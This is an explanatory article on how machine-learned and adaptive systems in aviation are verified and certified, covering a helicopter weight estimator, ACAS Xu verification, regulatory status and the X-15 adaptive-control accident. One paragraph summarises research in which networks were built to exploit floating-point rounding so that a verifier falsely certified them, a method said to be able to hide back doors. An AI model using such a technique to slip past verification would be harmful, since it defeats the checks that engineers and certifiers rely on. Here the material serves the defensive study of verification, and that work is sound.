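*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes the process for a network developed at Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA. Helicopters have no on-board weight sensor, so operators rely on a pessimistic sum of the weights of the airframe, crew, fuel and payload. The network instead estimates take-off weight from 14 flight parameters, including speed, altitude and engine power, sampled 25 times at half-second intervals. The team assumes the function needs level C.

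The developers train the network on recordings from Airbus's fleet, then test it on recordings they kept out of the training. Its average error must be below 3% of the maximum take-off weight, or 300 kg for a 10-tonne helicopter, though a single estimate can be further out. The test set must also be large enough to give a 99% probability that the average error across the whole operational design domain is within 5% of the measured one. For example, if the measured error is 3%, the average error across the domain could be 3.15%.

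Once the network passes, the developers export it from the training software to a neutral file format called ONNX. The file lists the network's operations, the connections between them and the value of every parameter. The program in the aircraft will use these values but needs no code to change them, so the procedure that adjusts them stays on the training computer.

Converting a network to run on an aircraft can require changing the network itself. Valot and colleagues want to run theirs on existing avionics computers and allow it one millisecond per estimate. The usual version of this type of network uses exponential functions, which take too long to calculate, and puts no limit on some internal values, so a sum could exceed the largest number the computer can store. The team therefore designed a modified version with clamps, which keep values within a set range. A change like this alters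 the network's answers, so it has to be made before the final training and tests to ensure that the network tested is the one that flies.

Engineers then check that the converted program matches the trained network. They could accept small discrepancies if they showed that the requirements still held. Valot and colleagues used the strictest criterion, requiring the two outputs to be identical to the last bit. They checked the program on two avionics computers with different processors and compilers. An exact match means that the error rate measured on the ground also applies to the program in the aircraft. But the comparison covers only the inputs tested, so engineers still have to verify the code by conventional means.

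Next, engineers put the code and the weights under configuration control, so every version has an identifier and every change is recorded. Valot and colleagues manage the weights as a separate data file with its own version because they expect to retrain the network more often than they rewrite the algorithm. New weights need their own safety analysis, but they don't invalidate the evidence about the code. Separating the two makes it possible to load the right code with the wrong weights, so engineers have to record which versions they tested together.

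The last step is to verify the files when the aircraft's computer loads them. A common method is to calculate a check value from every bit of the approved file and store it. The computer repeats the calculation on the copy it has loaded and does not run the function if the results differ. With a 32-bit check value, random corruption goes undetected about once in four billion cases. Someone who replaces the weights can also calculate a new check value, so protection against tampering requires a digital signature.

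A single altered bit may have no effect or may ruin the network. In the usual 32-bit number format, changing the lowest bit of a weight of 0.5 alters it by about 0.00000006, while changing the highest bit of its exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Bits in memory can also change after the model is loaded, which is a reason to repeat the check during the flight.

### Fixed weights and repeatable outputs

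The FAA describes learned AI as "fixed and deterministic algorithms", but being fixed and being deterministic are separate properties. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input and starting state. Fixing the weights removes only one of several causes of variation.

The most important of these is internal memory. The helicopter network is recurrent, meaning that it processes its 25 moments in order and carries some values forward from each to the next. A much simpler recurrent unit might calculate

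new value = 0.5 × old value + 0.5 × input.

Suppose the input is 10. The unit outputs 5 if the old value is 0 and 9 if the old value is 8, even though its two weights of 0.5 have not changed. The unit is deterministic if we count the old value as part of its starting state, but an engineer who replays only the last input will not reproduce the result.

Valot and colleagues set the network's memory to zero before each estimate, so the output depends only on the 25 moments in its input. They can do this because the function runs only at take-off and does not need the history of the flight. A network that follows a runway through successive camera images may need its memory to keep following the runway during a second of glare, and resetting it for every image would remove that benefit.

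If a network's memory is not reset between inputs, engineers have to test sequences of inputs. A thousand images give a thousand single tests, but a million ordered pairs and a billion ordered triples. Investigators also need a recording that goes back to the last reset to reproduce a fault. A network with a long memory could even adapt to a particular flight while its weights stayed fixed, for example by storing an estimate of a sensor's bias. It would count as a learned system, although it would behave somewhat like one that is still learning.

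Rounding is another cause of variation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0, but if the computer subtracts before adding the 1, the answer is 1. Graphics processors divide long sums among many small units and can combine the parts in a different order from run to run. The difference in the result is usually tiny, but it can reverse a decision that was close to a threshold.

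Some networks also use random numbers in operation, for example to estimate the uncertainty of their outputs by comparing several slightly different calculations. Engineers can fix the random seed and the order of addition, though this usually slows the network. If they do neither, a frozen model might fail a test it had passed before.

### Proofs about collision-avoidance networks

Freezing also lets engineers prove that a property holds for every input in a range, which testing cannot do. The proof treats the weights as constants, so it no longer applies if anyone changes a weight.

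The best-known examples concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. It belongs to the ACAS X family, which includes a replacement for TCAS II, the present system that alerts pilots to nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) explains that ACAS X uses a mathematical model of how encounters develop. A computer uses this model to calculate a score for every possible advisory in every situation and stores them in a table. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and issues the advisory with the best score.

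The full set of tables needs hundreds of gigabytes, too much for an aircraft's computer. Even a version of the horizontal ACAS Xu table with about 180 times fewer entries exceeds two gigabytes, while a current flight management computer may have 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained small neural networks to reproduce the table. The networks need less memory but introduce errors, and an error could turn an aircraft towards the one it is meant to avoid.

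In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues examined 45 of these networks with a verification program of the same name. Each network had 300 hidden neurons in six layers and output one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The neurons were ReLUs, which pass on a positive sum unchanged and replace a negative one with zero.

Reluplex searches for a counterexample. One property was that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, so Reluplex looks for an input that fits this description and produces that advisory. Because the weights are constants, each neuron's sum is a linear expression, and the only complication is that each ReLU may be on or off. Checking every combination for 300 neurons would mean checking 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

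Reluplex avoids most of these cases by leaving the on-or-off choices open at first. It solves the linear part, then adjusts any ReLU whose input and output do not match. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only if repeated adjustments to a neuron fail. If every remaining case leads to a contradiction, no counterexample exists, and the property holds for all the inputs in the description.

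Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, four of them on most of the networks and six on one network each. Seven held wherever the calculation finished, though the calculation for one of them timed out on four networks. Two had counterexamples, and the last timed out without a result. Engineers can use the counterexamples to correct errors before the network flies.

Reluplex's main weakness is that the computation it needs grows exponentially with the size of the network. Christensen and colleagues consider it practical for limited regions of the input space but not for checking that a network agrees with the whole table. They describe later methods that calculate the range of outputs a network can produce from a range of inputs and work better on larger networks. But in a comparison of several tools for collision avoidance, none was both complete, meaning able to settle every question,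 and able to handle large problems.

Checking a property such as "no all-clear with an aircraft dead ahead" also leaves most of the network's behaviour unchecked, so a network could satisfy all ten properties and still give worse advisories than the table in thousands of ordinary encounters.

### Storing the network's known errors

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) study a design, which they call a Safety Net, that corrects the network's errors one by one. Engineers compare the frozen network with the table, and wherever the two disagree, they store the table's answer in a small list of exceptions. In flight, the computer checks the list first and uses the network only if the situation is not listed.

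The team worked with two simplified, open-source systems, HCAS, which gives horizontal advisories, and VCAS, which gives vertical ones. In the best arrangements, the network reproduced at least 97% of the data and the list covered the rest. Together, the network and list took up almost a thousand times less space than the table for HCAS and more than ten times less for VCAS. The most efficient networks had three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 neurons.

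Relying on a list of known errors only works with a frozen network, because the list records the errors of one particular set of weights. Retraining might correct half of those errors and introduce new ones in situations the list does not cover. The retrained network would need a new comparison and a new list.

Correct answers are guaranteed only at the points in the table. Real distances and angles usually lie between those points, where Christensen and colleagues have not compared the learned model with the table. An earlier study of the same idea covered continuous regions. It divided the input space into 304,000 boxes and used formal verification to check each one, using tools such as Reluplex on boxes that a faster method could not settle. But the study covered only one value of the time to closest approach and one pair of aircraft speeds. The complete ACAS X systems have up to ten thousand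 times as many states as the simplified tables, so it is still uncertain whether either approach will work at full size.

The design also requires engineers to list every input with its right answer. They can do so here because the network is only a compressed copy of an existing table, but engineers have no such table for runway images.

### When the proof and the program disagree

Reluplex and most similar tools assume exact arithmetic, but the aircraft's computer rounds the result of almost every operation. A property that holds under exact arithmetic can therefore fail in the onboard program.

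Suppose a network scores a left turn as (*x* + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 and a right turn as 0, and the higher score wins. In exact arithmetic, the first score is simply *x*, so an engineer can prove that the network turns left whenever *x* is positive. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, any positive *x* below 4 is lost to rounding in the first addition. Both scores are zero, and the direction depends on how the programmer chose to break ties.

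An attacker might choose such numbers deliberately, though no designer would choose them by accident. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues built networks that exploit rounding in this way. A leading verifier wrongly certified them as robust, and the same method could hide a back door in any network. The researchers' simplest defence against this attack was to alter the weights very slightly, but they expected other numerical attacks to be possible.

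Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021) that networks nobody has tampered with can have the problem too. A verifier had proved that no alteration below a certain size could change an image classifier's answer for a given image, but they found smaller alterations that did change it when the program ran. They looked for cases where the proof had almost no margin, so their work does not show how often rounding would matter in normal use.

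The likely size of the error depends on the number format. A 32-bit operation can be wrong by about 6 × 10⁻⁸ of its result. When a neuron adds 50 products, the total rounding error can reach about 3 × 10⁻⁶ of the combined size of the terms, and later layers may enlarge it. A proof with a margin of 1% would probably still hold. In a 16-bit format, which developers use to save memory and time, the same calculation gives an error of up to 2.4%, which exceeds that margin.

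Valot and colleagues address rounding with a separate requirement that the estimated weight change by less than a thousandth of its range when every input changes by the smallest step the computer can represent. Their bit-for-bit comparison would not reveal the mismatch with a proof about exact numbers, because the trained network and the aircraft's program both round and can produce identical results that differ from the exact ones.

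Engineers can require a margin larger than the worst rounding error, or use a verifier that models the computer's arithmetic, including the order of operations. A proof from such a verifier holds only for a particular compiler and processor, so moving the frozen weights to new hardware could require a new proof. A point-by-point comparison such as the DLR team's avoids the difficulty if engineers run it on the program that will run in flight.

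### Learned errors and a changing environment

A frozen network keeps every mistake it learned, and each aircraft in a fleet carries the same copy. If the network misreads one airport's runway in low winter sun, every aircraft that lands there in those conditions may get the same wrong answer. An error that looked rare in testing could then occur a dozen times in one morning.

A proof does not help if the reference answer is wrong. A Safety Net reproduces the collision-avoidance table exactly at the listed points, including any bad advice. If the table is based on a model in which other aircraft turn more gently than they really do, the network will give advice suited to gentle turns.

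Unfamiliar inputs are harder still. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA wants evidence that there are no safety gaps within the operational design domain, and suggests dividing the domain into small cells and checking the data in each. This is manageable with two or three quantities, but dividing each of the helicopter network's 14 parameters into ten ranges gives 10¹⁴ cells for a single moment, and 10³⁵⁰ for all 25 moments. Most of these combinations are physically impossible or never occur, but engineers would have to establish which ones they can leave out.

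Valot and colleagues use two safeguards. Written rules mark the weight estimate as invalid when a parameter is outside the domain, or in a part of it where the network performs badly or has too little data. A second learned model is meant to detect inputs unlike the training data. It uses unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without labelled answers and which the forthcoming industry standard does not yet cover.

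Operating conditions can also come to differ from the training data after the model is frozen. An airport might replace its approach lights, or a helicopter with worn engines might need a different power setting to lift the same load. The FAA expects developers to allow for the conditions a product will meet over its whole life. It would handle later changes through its continued operational safety programme, as it does for conventional equipment.

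Freezing a model makes this kind of drift easier to detect. If a frozen model's errors increase from one year to the next, the cause must lie in its inputs, its surroundings or the hardware, because the model has not changed. With a system that keeps learning, engineers would also have to consider whether it had learned something wrong.

### What the regulators' texts say about learning in flight

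The FAA's roadmap separates learned from learning systems because they need different kinds of evidence. Nobody can approve every version of a system that changes in service, so the safety argument has to cover the learning process. The FAA thinks approving such systems may require new regulations, for example on active monitoring or repeated certification. The roadmap avoids the common terms "offline" and "online" learning because readers might take "online" to mean connected to the Internet.

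Learning systems are also a lower priority for the agency. In 2024 it thought internationally agreed methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years, but it expected learning systems to remain at the earliest research stage for more than three years. The roadmap has no legal force. It scheduled papers on particular uses of machine learning for early 2026 but gave no date for formal advisory circulars.

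EASA has gone further towards binding rules. Its Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, dated 10 November 2025, responds to the European Union's AI Act with what EASA calls detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the specifications cover supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning. They apply to systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. EASA has left reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for later.

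None of these categories determines whether a model may change in flight. Developers can train a controller by trial and error in a simulator and then freeze it, and a supervised model can in principle keep learning in service if it receives correct answers. EASA's public summary of the proposal does not mention learning in flight.

The proposal had not become law by the autumn of 2026, and EASA (2026) still described it as a proposal in a paper for a September conference. EASA had consulted on it for three months and planned a second notice in 2026 to apply the general framework to each area of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*). In June, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of a separate, non-binding concept paper. The draft adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human involvement, and comments closed on 12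 August.

The joint industry standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, most clearly excludes in-flight learning. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the two standards bodies to an FAA meeting, says the first issue covers only "non-adaptive" supervised learning, up to level C. The presenters say that allowing only offline learning limits risk. A second issue will cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning.

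The standard is late. A first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. In late 2026, EUROCAE's web page *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still listed ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. An analysis of what reinforcement learning would add is due in mid-2027.

### Whether learning in flight is banned

Hayes and Skogstad (2025) make a stronger claim in *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos*. They write that aviation permits AI only in "non-safety related activities and tasks" and that machine learning "is banned during in flight operations", but they cite no source. The study draws on public documents and interviews with ten specialists in aviation safety or AI. The claim, however, appears in the abstract and background section, before they report any interviews.

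They accurately describe current practice, in which AI software on an aircraft comes with a fixed database and developers can use data from a flight only after further development and recertification. This matches what the FAA calls a learned system. The interviews also show why people in the industry are wary of anything else. One specialist asked whether it makes sense to certify in advance a system designed to evolve.

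Neither the FAA nor ED-324 explicitly bans systems that keep learning in flight. The FAA calls them "ongoing research topics". ED-324 excludes them from its first issue, but an industry standard is only one way to satisfy a regulator, and an applicant can propose another. For airliners, the effect is still much the same as a ban, because the applicant has to show that the equipment is safe and no regulator has accepted a method for showing this about a system that keeps changing. Several experimental aircraft have flown with controllers that adapted in flight.

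The claim about non-safety uses is weaker. Hayes and Skogstad give two versions of it. Their abstract uses "non-safety related", while their background section says that AI is restricted to systems that are "not safety-critical", a much looser limit. The industry committee is writing ED-324 for functions up to level C. Level C functions are not among the most critical, but their failure can injure people. EASA says its 2024 concept paper anticipates requirements for "safety-related" machine learning. The paper's worked cases include a camera system that guides landings and an automatic taxiing system. These documents show only what the regulators are preparing to approve, not existing approvals.

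ACAS X is the most awkward case for the claim that AI has no safety-critical role in aircraft. The FAA cites it as an example of AI already in use, and says that its standards replaced the older scenario-based design with "weighted risk models developed through machine learning". Collision avoidance is plainly a safety function. But the FAA uses "machine learning" loosely here. According to Christensen and colleagues, the advisories come from a table that a computer calculated from a mathematical model, and the neural networks are a later proposal for compressing that table. Someone who counts only trained networks as AI could therefore accept that ACAS X is safety-critical and still maintain the claim.

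Either way, the ACAS X table does not change in flight. Hayes and Skogstad's claim would have been better supported if they had written that regulators have no accepted method for approving learning in flight and expect the first learned systems to perform the less critical functions.

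## Systems that keep learning in flight

Engineers design a frozen flight controller on the assumption that they know how the aircraft responds to its control surfaces. Ice on the wings, a jammed rudder or a poor aerodynamic model can make the real response quite different from the expected one, and the controller then moves the surfaces too much or too little. Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024) argue in *Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* that a controller designed on the ground can do little about unforeseen failures, partly because nobody has a reliable model of the damaged aircraft. They prefer a controller that learns the new response in flight.

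The crew of United flight 232 had to steer by adjusting the thrust of their engines by hand. In *AI and safety*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, Ladkin (2018) recalls that NASA later flew an MD-11 airliner that turned the pilot's ordinary commands into differences in thrust.

### A simple adaptive law

Suppose a controller receives a commanded roll rate *r*, in degrees per second, and deflects the ailerons by *θr* degrees. Each degree of deflection makes the aircraft roll at *b* degrees per second. The aircraft therefore rolls at *bθr*, which matches the command if *θ* is 1/*b*. On an ice-free aircraft *b* is 2, so the designer sets *θ* to 0.5. Ice then halves *b* to 1, and the aircraft rolls at half the commanded rate until *θ* rises to 1.

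An adaptive law can make this correction without anyone measuring *b*. It changes *θ* in proportion to the tracking error *e*, the commanded rate minus the actual one:

rate of change of *θ* = *γ* × *e* × *r*

The designer chooses the learning rate *γ*. Multiplying by *r* gives the correction the right sign in both left and right rolls. With *γ* at 0.01 and a command of 10 degrees per second, the error starts at 5 degrees per second. After three seconds, *θ* reaches about 0.98 and the error falls to a quarter of a degree per second.

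Sensor noise can push the parameter *θ* the wrong way. Many adaptive laws multiply the error by the measured roll rate instead of the command. In level flight with no command, the measured rate is only noise and the error is the same noise with the opposite sign, so their product is never positive and doesn't average out to zero. If the noise has a standard deviation of half a degree per second, *θ* falls by 0.15 every minute while the aircraft flies straight, and the pilot doesn't notice until the next turn.

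A delay in the measurement can make the law unstable. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the example still settles smoothly at a command of 10 degrees per second. But the speed of the correction grows with the square of the command. At 30 degrees per second *θ* changes nine times as fast, overshoots before the error signal catches up, and swings further each time. (This loop is stable only while *γr*²*b* multiplied by the delay is below *π*/2, or about 1.57. The two cases give 0.2 and 1.8.)

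Saturation, in which a control reaches its limit, causes a different error. If the ailerons stop at 15 degrees and the pilot of the iced aircraft commands 20 degrees per second, the aircraft rolls at only 15 degrees per second. No value of *θ* can remove the remaining error, but the law keeps raising *θ* by 1 every second, so after three seconds *θ* has gone from its correct value of 1 to 4. If the pilot then commands 3 degrees per second, the aircraft rolls at 12.

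### The X-15's self-adjusting gains

All three problems appeared on the X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew above 350,000 feet and reached six times the speed of sound. A B-52 bomber carried it up and released it for a flight of about 12 minutes. At the top of a high flight, the air was too thin for the control surfaces to work, so small rockets turned the aircraft instead. During re-entry, the surfaces became effective again very quickly, so no single controller setting suited the whole flight.

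NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes the remedy used on the third X-15. The system compared the aircraft's actual rate of rotation with the rate from a simple model of the ideal response, then multiplied the difference by a gain to set how far the control surfaces moved. A "gain changer" raised the gain until the control loop was about to oscillate, detected the first small oscillation, and kept its size below a set level. The highest usable gain depends on how effective the control surfaces are, so the system could adjust itself without air data or an accurate aerodynamic model.

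The third aircraft made 65 flights with this system. On some flights, one half of the horizontal tail carried an experimental coating over a centimetre thick, which roughly approximated ice. The pilots noticed no change in handling. The gain changer helped most in re-entry, where it damped the aircraft's swings before the air thickened. In other phases of flight, pilots rated the aircraft about the same as the other two X-15s, which had fixed gains.

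The gains were not at their ideal values most of the time. The gain changer could not distinguish the start of an instability from turbulence, electrical noise or the pilot's stick movements, so it often lowered the gain when nothing was wrong. On one flight, electrical noise reduced the gains so far that the pilot switched from automatic to manual thruster control.

Before the first flight, engineers had to filter out signals that could make the tail structure vibrate, but the filter's delay caused other oscillations. They compromised by lowering both the maximum and the minimum gain.

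Saturation was the most dangerous of the three. Large or rapid commands overloaded the electronics and hid the small oscillation that the gain changer monitored, so it kept raising the gain past the point of stability. On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll, because the same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and pitch control was using all their available movement.

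The designers had limited both the gains and how far the electronic system could move the surfaces. NASA concluded that the limit on surface movement had no real meaning, because the pilot could make larger commands through the parallel mechanical linkage, which immediately saturated the electronics. The system also had two redundant channels, and pilots generally didn't notice when an electronic component failed, partly because the gain adjusted to compensate. They therefore had no reason to fly more gently after a failure. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, add that the adaptive systems NASA flew were experimental or prototype equipment that nobody had seriously tried to optimise.

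### The accident of November 1967

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the loss of this aircraft on 15 November 1967 as the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. The pilot was Major Michael Adams.

According to Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, the trouble started when the motor of a measuring probe in a wingtip experiment began arcing one minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet. The arcing disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Warning lights came on for the flight computer and instruments. Adams switched his main attitude display to a mode that pilots used only occasionally, and the evidence suggests that he later read it as if it were in the normal mode. The aircraft drifted sideways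 and entered a spin at close to five times the speed of sound.

After three turns, the aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the adaptive system began to oscillate, driving the control surfaces to the ends of their travel as fast as they could move. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that.

Barshi and colleagues attribute the accident to several causes, not the adaptive system alone. They call the lack of environmental testing of the probe a latent cause and hold management responsible for it. In their view, the proximate cause was that neither the aircraft's design nor ground control alerted Adams to possible control problems and false data. They think he would very likely have survived if ground control had aborted the mission at the first clear signs of malfunction. They list the adaptive system's known tendency to oscillate near maximum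 gain and the dual-mode display as contributing factors. The original investigators had speculated about spatial disorientation, but the later review found no evidence that it impaired Adams during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2015), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, also stress how much the electrical and instrument failures influenced his decisions.

The two NASA accounts differ on the final seconds. Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to loads from the oscillating surfaces. The 1971 report says instead that saturation left the aircraft without effective control or damping, so the motions left over from the spin continued until they exceeded its structural limits. In both accounts, the control system failed to steady the aircraft after it had left the spin.

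Adams was supposed to disengage the adaptive system when he took manual control of the thrusters, but he apparently forgot. Barshi and colleagues believe that disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation. A switch is a weak safeguard if a pilot must remember to use it while already dealing with false instrument readings and a heavy workload.

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, simulated the aircraft and its controller, representing the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one of the tail surfaces. The simulation reproduced the drift in heading, the dive, the spin and the oscillating gains, but not the recovery from the spin or the exaggerated wing-rocking that preceded the drift. The 80% loss is an assumption, so the simulation shows one way the accident could have happened.

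### Neural networks on an F-15 and an F-18

The X-15 system adjusted one gain for each axis, whereas NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System, which flew on a modified F-15 fighter in the 2000s, used a neural network that adapted in flight. Its purpose, according to Ladkin, was to keep a damaged fighter controllable through the pilot's usual controls. Engineers simulated the damage in software, for example by holding one of the horizontal tail surfaces still. With the network adapting, the pitch response generally improved, but the aircraft also tended to oscillate in roll, with the pilots' corrections out of step with its movements.

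A likely reason for this mixed result is that the pilot of a damaged aircraft is also adapting, by learning how far to move the stick. If the network changes the aircraft's response at the same time, the pilot and the network may each overcorrect for the other.

NASA later flew adaptive controllers on a full-scale F-18. NASA test pilot Less says the controllers might improve safety after structural damage or control-surface failures. The aircraft had a research flight computer in addition to its production one, so the experiment did not replace the normal control laws.

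A large advantage of simulated damage for the test crew is that it disappears when the pilot switches the experiment off, leaving an undamaged aircraft with a controller designed for it. A crew with real damage could only return to a controller that no longer fits the aircraft.

### Reinforcement learning on a Cessna Citation

The German Aerospace Center and Delft University of Technology have developed a controller that starts with no model of the aircraft and no previous training. Konatala and colleagues flew it on a Cessna Citation II business jet. They believe this was the first time an automatic control system using online reinforcement learning had flown on an aircraft certified to Europe's large-aeroplane rules.

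A thousand times a second, the controller estimates how a small change in a control surface alters the aircraft's motion over the next instant. It fits this estimate to recent measurements and gives older ones less weight. It also estimates the total future cost of its present way of flying,

*V* = *c*₀ + *dc*₁ + *d*²*c*₂ + …,

where each *c* combines the tracking error with the size of the control movement at one time step, and *d* is a number below 1 that makes distant costs count for less. It updates this second estimate 20 times a second and then picks the surface movement that makes *V* smallest. Because the designers assume that *V* is a quadratic function of the aircraft's state, a formula gives the best movement, and the controller does not have to try random actions in the air.

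Giving older measurements less weight lets the controller respond to a sudden change, but it causes a problem in steady flight. If each measurement lost 0.1% of its weight at every update, one that was ten seconds old would have almost no weight. After a short period of steady flight, the estimate would depend largely on sensor noise, as in the simple law above.

Konatala and colleagues report that the controller learned to follow commanded pitch and roll rates and that its learning stayed stable, although some trials had difficulties. The tests were tightly restricted. The controller handled one axis at a time while the other surfaces stayed at their trimmed positions. A computer generated the commands, which the team selected so that the airspeed would stay nearly constant. Engineers monitored critical data live, and the Citation kept its ordinary mechanical connection from the pilots'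 yoke and pedals to the control surfaces.

Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*, list 15 requirements for the controller and tested 11 of them. The other four were learning in turbulence, the quality of the response (such as overshoot), tolerance of an engine failure, and handling qualities for a pilot. They lowered the flaps and landing gear as an indirect test of adaptation to failure. This changes the aerodynamics noticeably, but the change is symmetrical, familiar and intended by the aircraft's designers. The flights therefore show that such a controller can learn to fly an undamaged aircraft in restricted conditions, but not that it can fly a damaged aircraft in bad conditions, which is the reason for using one.

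### Choosing among frozen controllers

Designers can get some of the benefit of in-flight learning by preparing several frozen controllers, for example one for a healthy aircraft, one for an iced wing and one for a jammed elevator, and using a fixed rule to select among them. Engineers can then test every controller, and every switch from one to another, before the flight.

The other two X-15s worked roughly like this. Barshi and colleagues note that the pilots of those aircraft could choose the control gains. The two aircraft earned ratings similar to the adaptive X-15's in most phases of flight, so a few fixed settings can evidently provide much of the benefit of continuous adaptation. The two aircraft did worse in re-entry, when conditions changed too quickly.

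The number of controllers grows fast if designers try to cover damage. An aircraft with eight control surfaces, each of which could jam in three representative positions, has 24 possible single failures and 252 possible combinations of two. The selector must also diagnose the failure correctly, and an aircraft with a torn wing may not match any of the prepared cases. I expect most certifiers to prefer this approach for known failures, since all the evidence they already ask for still applies.

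### Adapting within proven bounds

A second alternative lets the parameters change, but only within a range that engineers have analysed. In the roll example, they might keep *θ* between 0.4 and 1.2. The saturated law could then make the next roll at most 20% too fast, instead of four times too fast, and noise could not push *θ* below 0.4. The limit also restricts how far the system can adapt. If damage cut *b* to 0.5, the aircraft would need a *θ* of 2, and with *θ* capped at 1.2 it would roll at only 60% of the commanded rate.

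A controller that is stable at every fixed setting can become unstable while the setting is changing. Besides checking each value in the range, engineers therefore have to limit how fast the parameters change, or prove that the aircraft and the adaptive law are stable together.

Dydek and colleagues take the second approach. Their redesigned X-15 controller starts from a set of conventional gains, calculated in advance for different flight conditions, and adds an adaptive correction. The controller calculates how much of the tracking error comes from a saturated control and adapts only to the rest. In the roll example, the controller commanded 20 degrees of aileron but the aileron moved only 15. That shortfall accounts for the whole roll-rate error of 5 degrees per second, so the controller leaves *θ* unchanged.

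In simulation, this controller recovered from the same failure that had caused the original controller to lose control, and it completed the manoeuvre. Dydek and colleagues claim that every X-15 flight would have been safe with such a controller, but the simulation does not support so broad a claim. Their proof covers control surfaces that lose effectiveness and limits on how far a surface can move. In the real accident, the surfaces also reached the maximum speed at which they could move, the instruments were misleading, and a person was flying. The simulation replaced the pilot with a simple automatic controller.

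A Simplex-style monitor could also limit the learning by handing control to a frozen backup. This works well if the learning goes wrong in an undamaged aircraft. After damage, the backup may be unable to fly the aircraft, and the monitor's limits on which states are recoverable may also be wrong, because engineers calculated them for an intact aircraft. The protection is therefore weakest in the emergencies that justify adaptation. Designers can reduce this problem by keeping adaptation off until a separate system detects damage, but that system has to be reliable enough not to switch adaptation on needlessly.

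### Whether anyone can certify the learning

The usual argument against certifying a system that keeps learning in flight is that nobody can approve each new version in advance, and that test hours flown before a change are weak evidence about the version after it. One specialist Hayes and Skogstad interviewed pointed out that every round of training can create hazards that nobody considered in earlier versions. Ladkin applies the argument to the strictest failure target, 10⁻⁹ per hour. He thinks engineers might certify a network trained before flight if they can prove its stability, but cannot show such a low risk for one that trains in operation.

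The argument is weaker for simple adaptive laws. The rule that changes *θ* is itself fixed code, and engineers can treat *θ* as another quantity that varies during the flight, like speed or height, and analyse the whole system over every permitted value. This is difficult but conceivable for one gain per axis, whereas a network with thousands of changing weights is far beyond the methods engineers use to verify even small frozen networks.

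The FAA suggests that developers would have to build safety assurance into the learning itself or into the operating environment, and it wants new safeguards against a system that learns something inaccurate or too specific to one situation. To assure the learning process, developers would probably need to prove what the update rule can do, check in flight that the proof's assumptions still hold, reject bad data before the system learns from it, and restore a known set of parameters if performance gets worse. An interviewee in Hayes and Skogstad's study proposed constraining the system's outcomes to an expected range, which is a form of bounded adaptation.

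Konatala and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the FAA had not certified any adaptive flight control system for use in American national airspace. The gaps they list include a lack of agreed specifications, proofs of stability, realistic simulations of nonlinear effects and effective monitoring tools.

The risk from in-flight learning also depends on how long the system keeps what it has learned. If a controller returns to its approved parameters before each take-off, an error it learns lasts for one flight at most, and every aircraft in the fleet starts each flight with the same software. If it carries its changes forward, the software gradually diverges between aircraft, and a fault found in one may not exist in the others. Repeated certification would detect some of these changes but would not cover what the system learns between inspections.

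## Safety analysis after each run and each update

A learned system can still improve after it enters service if the learning happens on the ground. The FAA allows designers to record data in service, train the model further and release updated versions, but it requires safety assurance for each new version. The work forms a cycle:

1. The aircraft flies with a fixed version and records the flight.
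2. Engineers review the recordings for anomalies and for departures from the operational design domain.
3. They decide whether to change the model.
4. If they change it, they retrain it on the ground and freeze the result.
5. They analyse what else the change affects.
6. They repeat the tests.
7. Somebody with the authority to refuse approves the new version, and technicians load it.

After a run, reviewers decide whether the version that has just flown may fly again. Approving a new version is a separate decision, because that version has never flown. An uneventful flight with version 4 is no reason to approve version 5. A bad flight may be a reason to ground version 4, but it does not make version 5 any safer. People confuse the two decisions most easily after an incident, when a retrained model looks like a solution because it handles the recorded incident correctly.

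### Reviewing a run

Reviewers need the model's inputs and outputs, the contents of any internal memory, the monitor's decisions, the aircraft's movements, and the version numbers of the code and weights. A small colour camera that takes 30 images a second, each 360 by 200 pixels, produces about 23 gigabytes an hour without compression. Saving only the seconds around each alarm would need much less storage, but it would discard the recordings of errors that no monitor detected. Engineers therefore also need to check a large random sample of uneventful flights. If an undetected error affects one approach in a thousand, a sample of 100 approaches has only about a 10% chance of including it.

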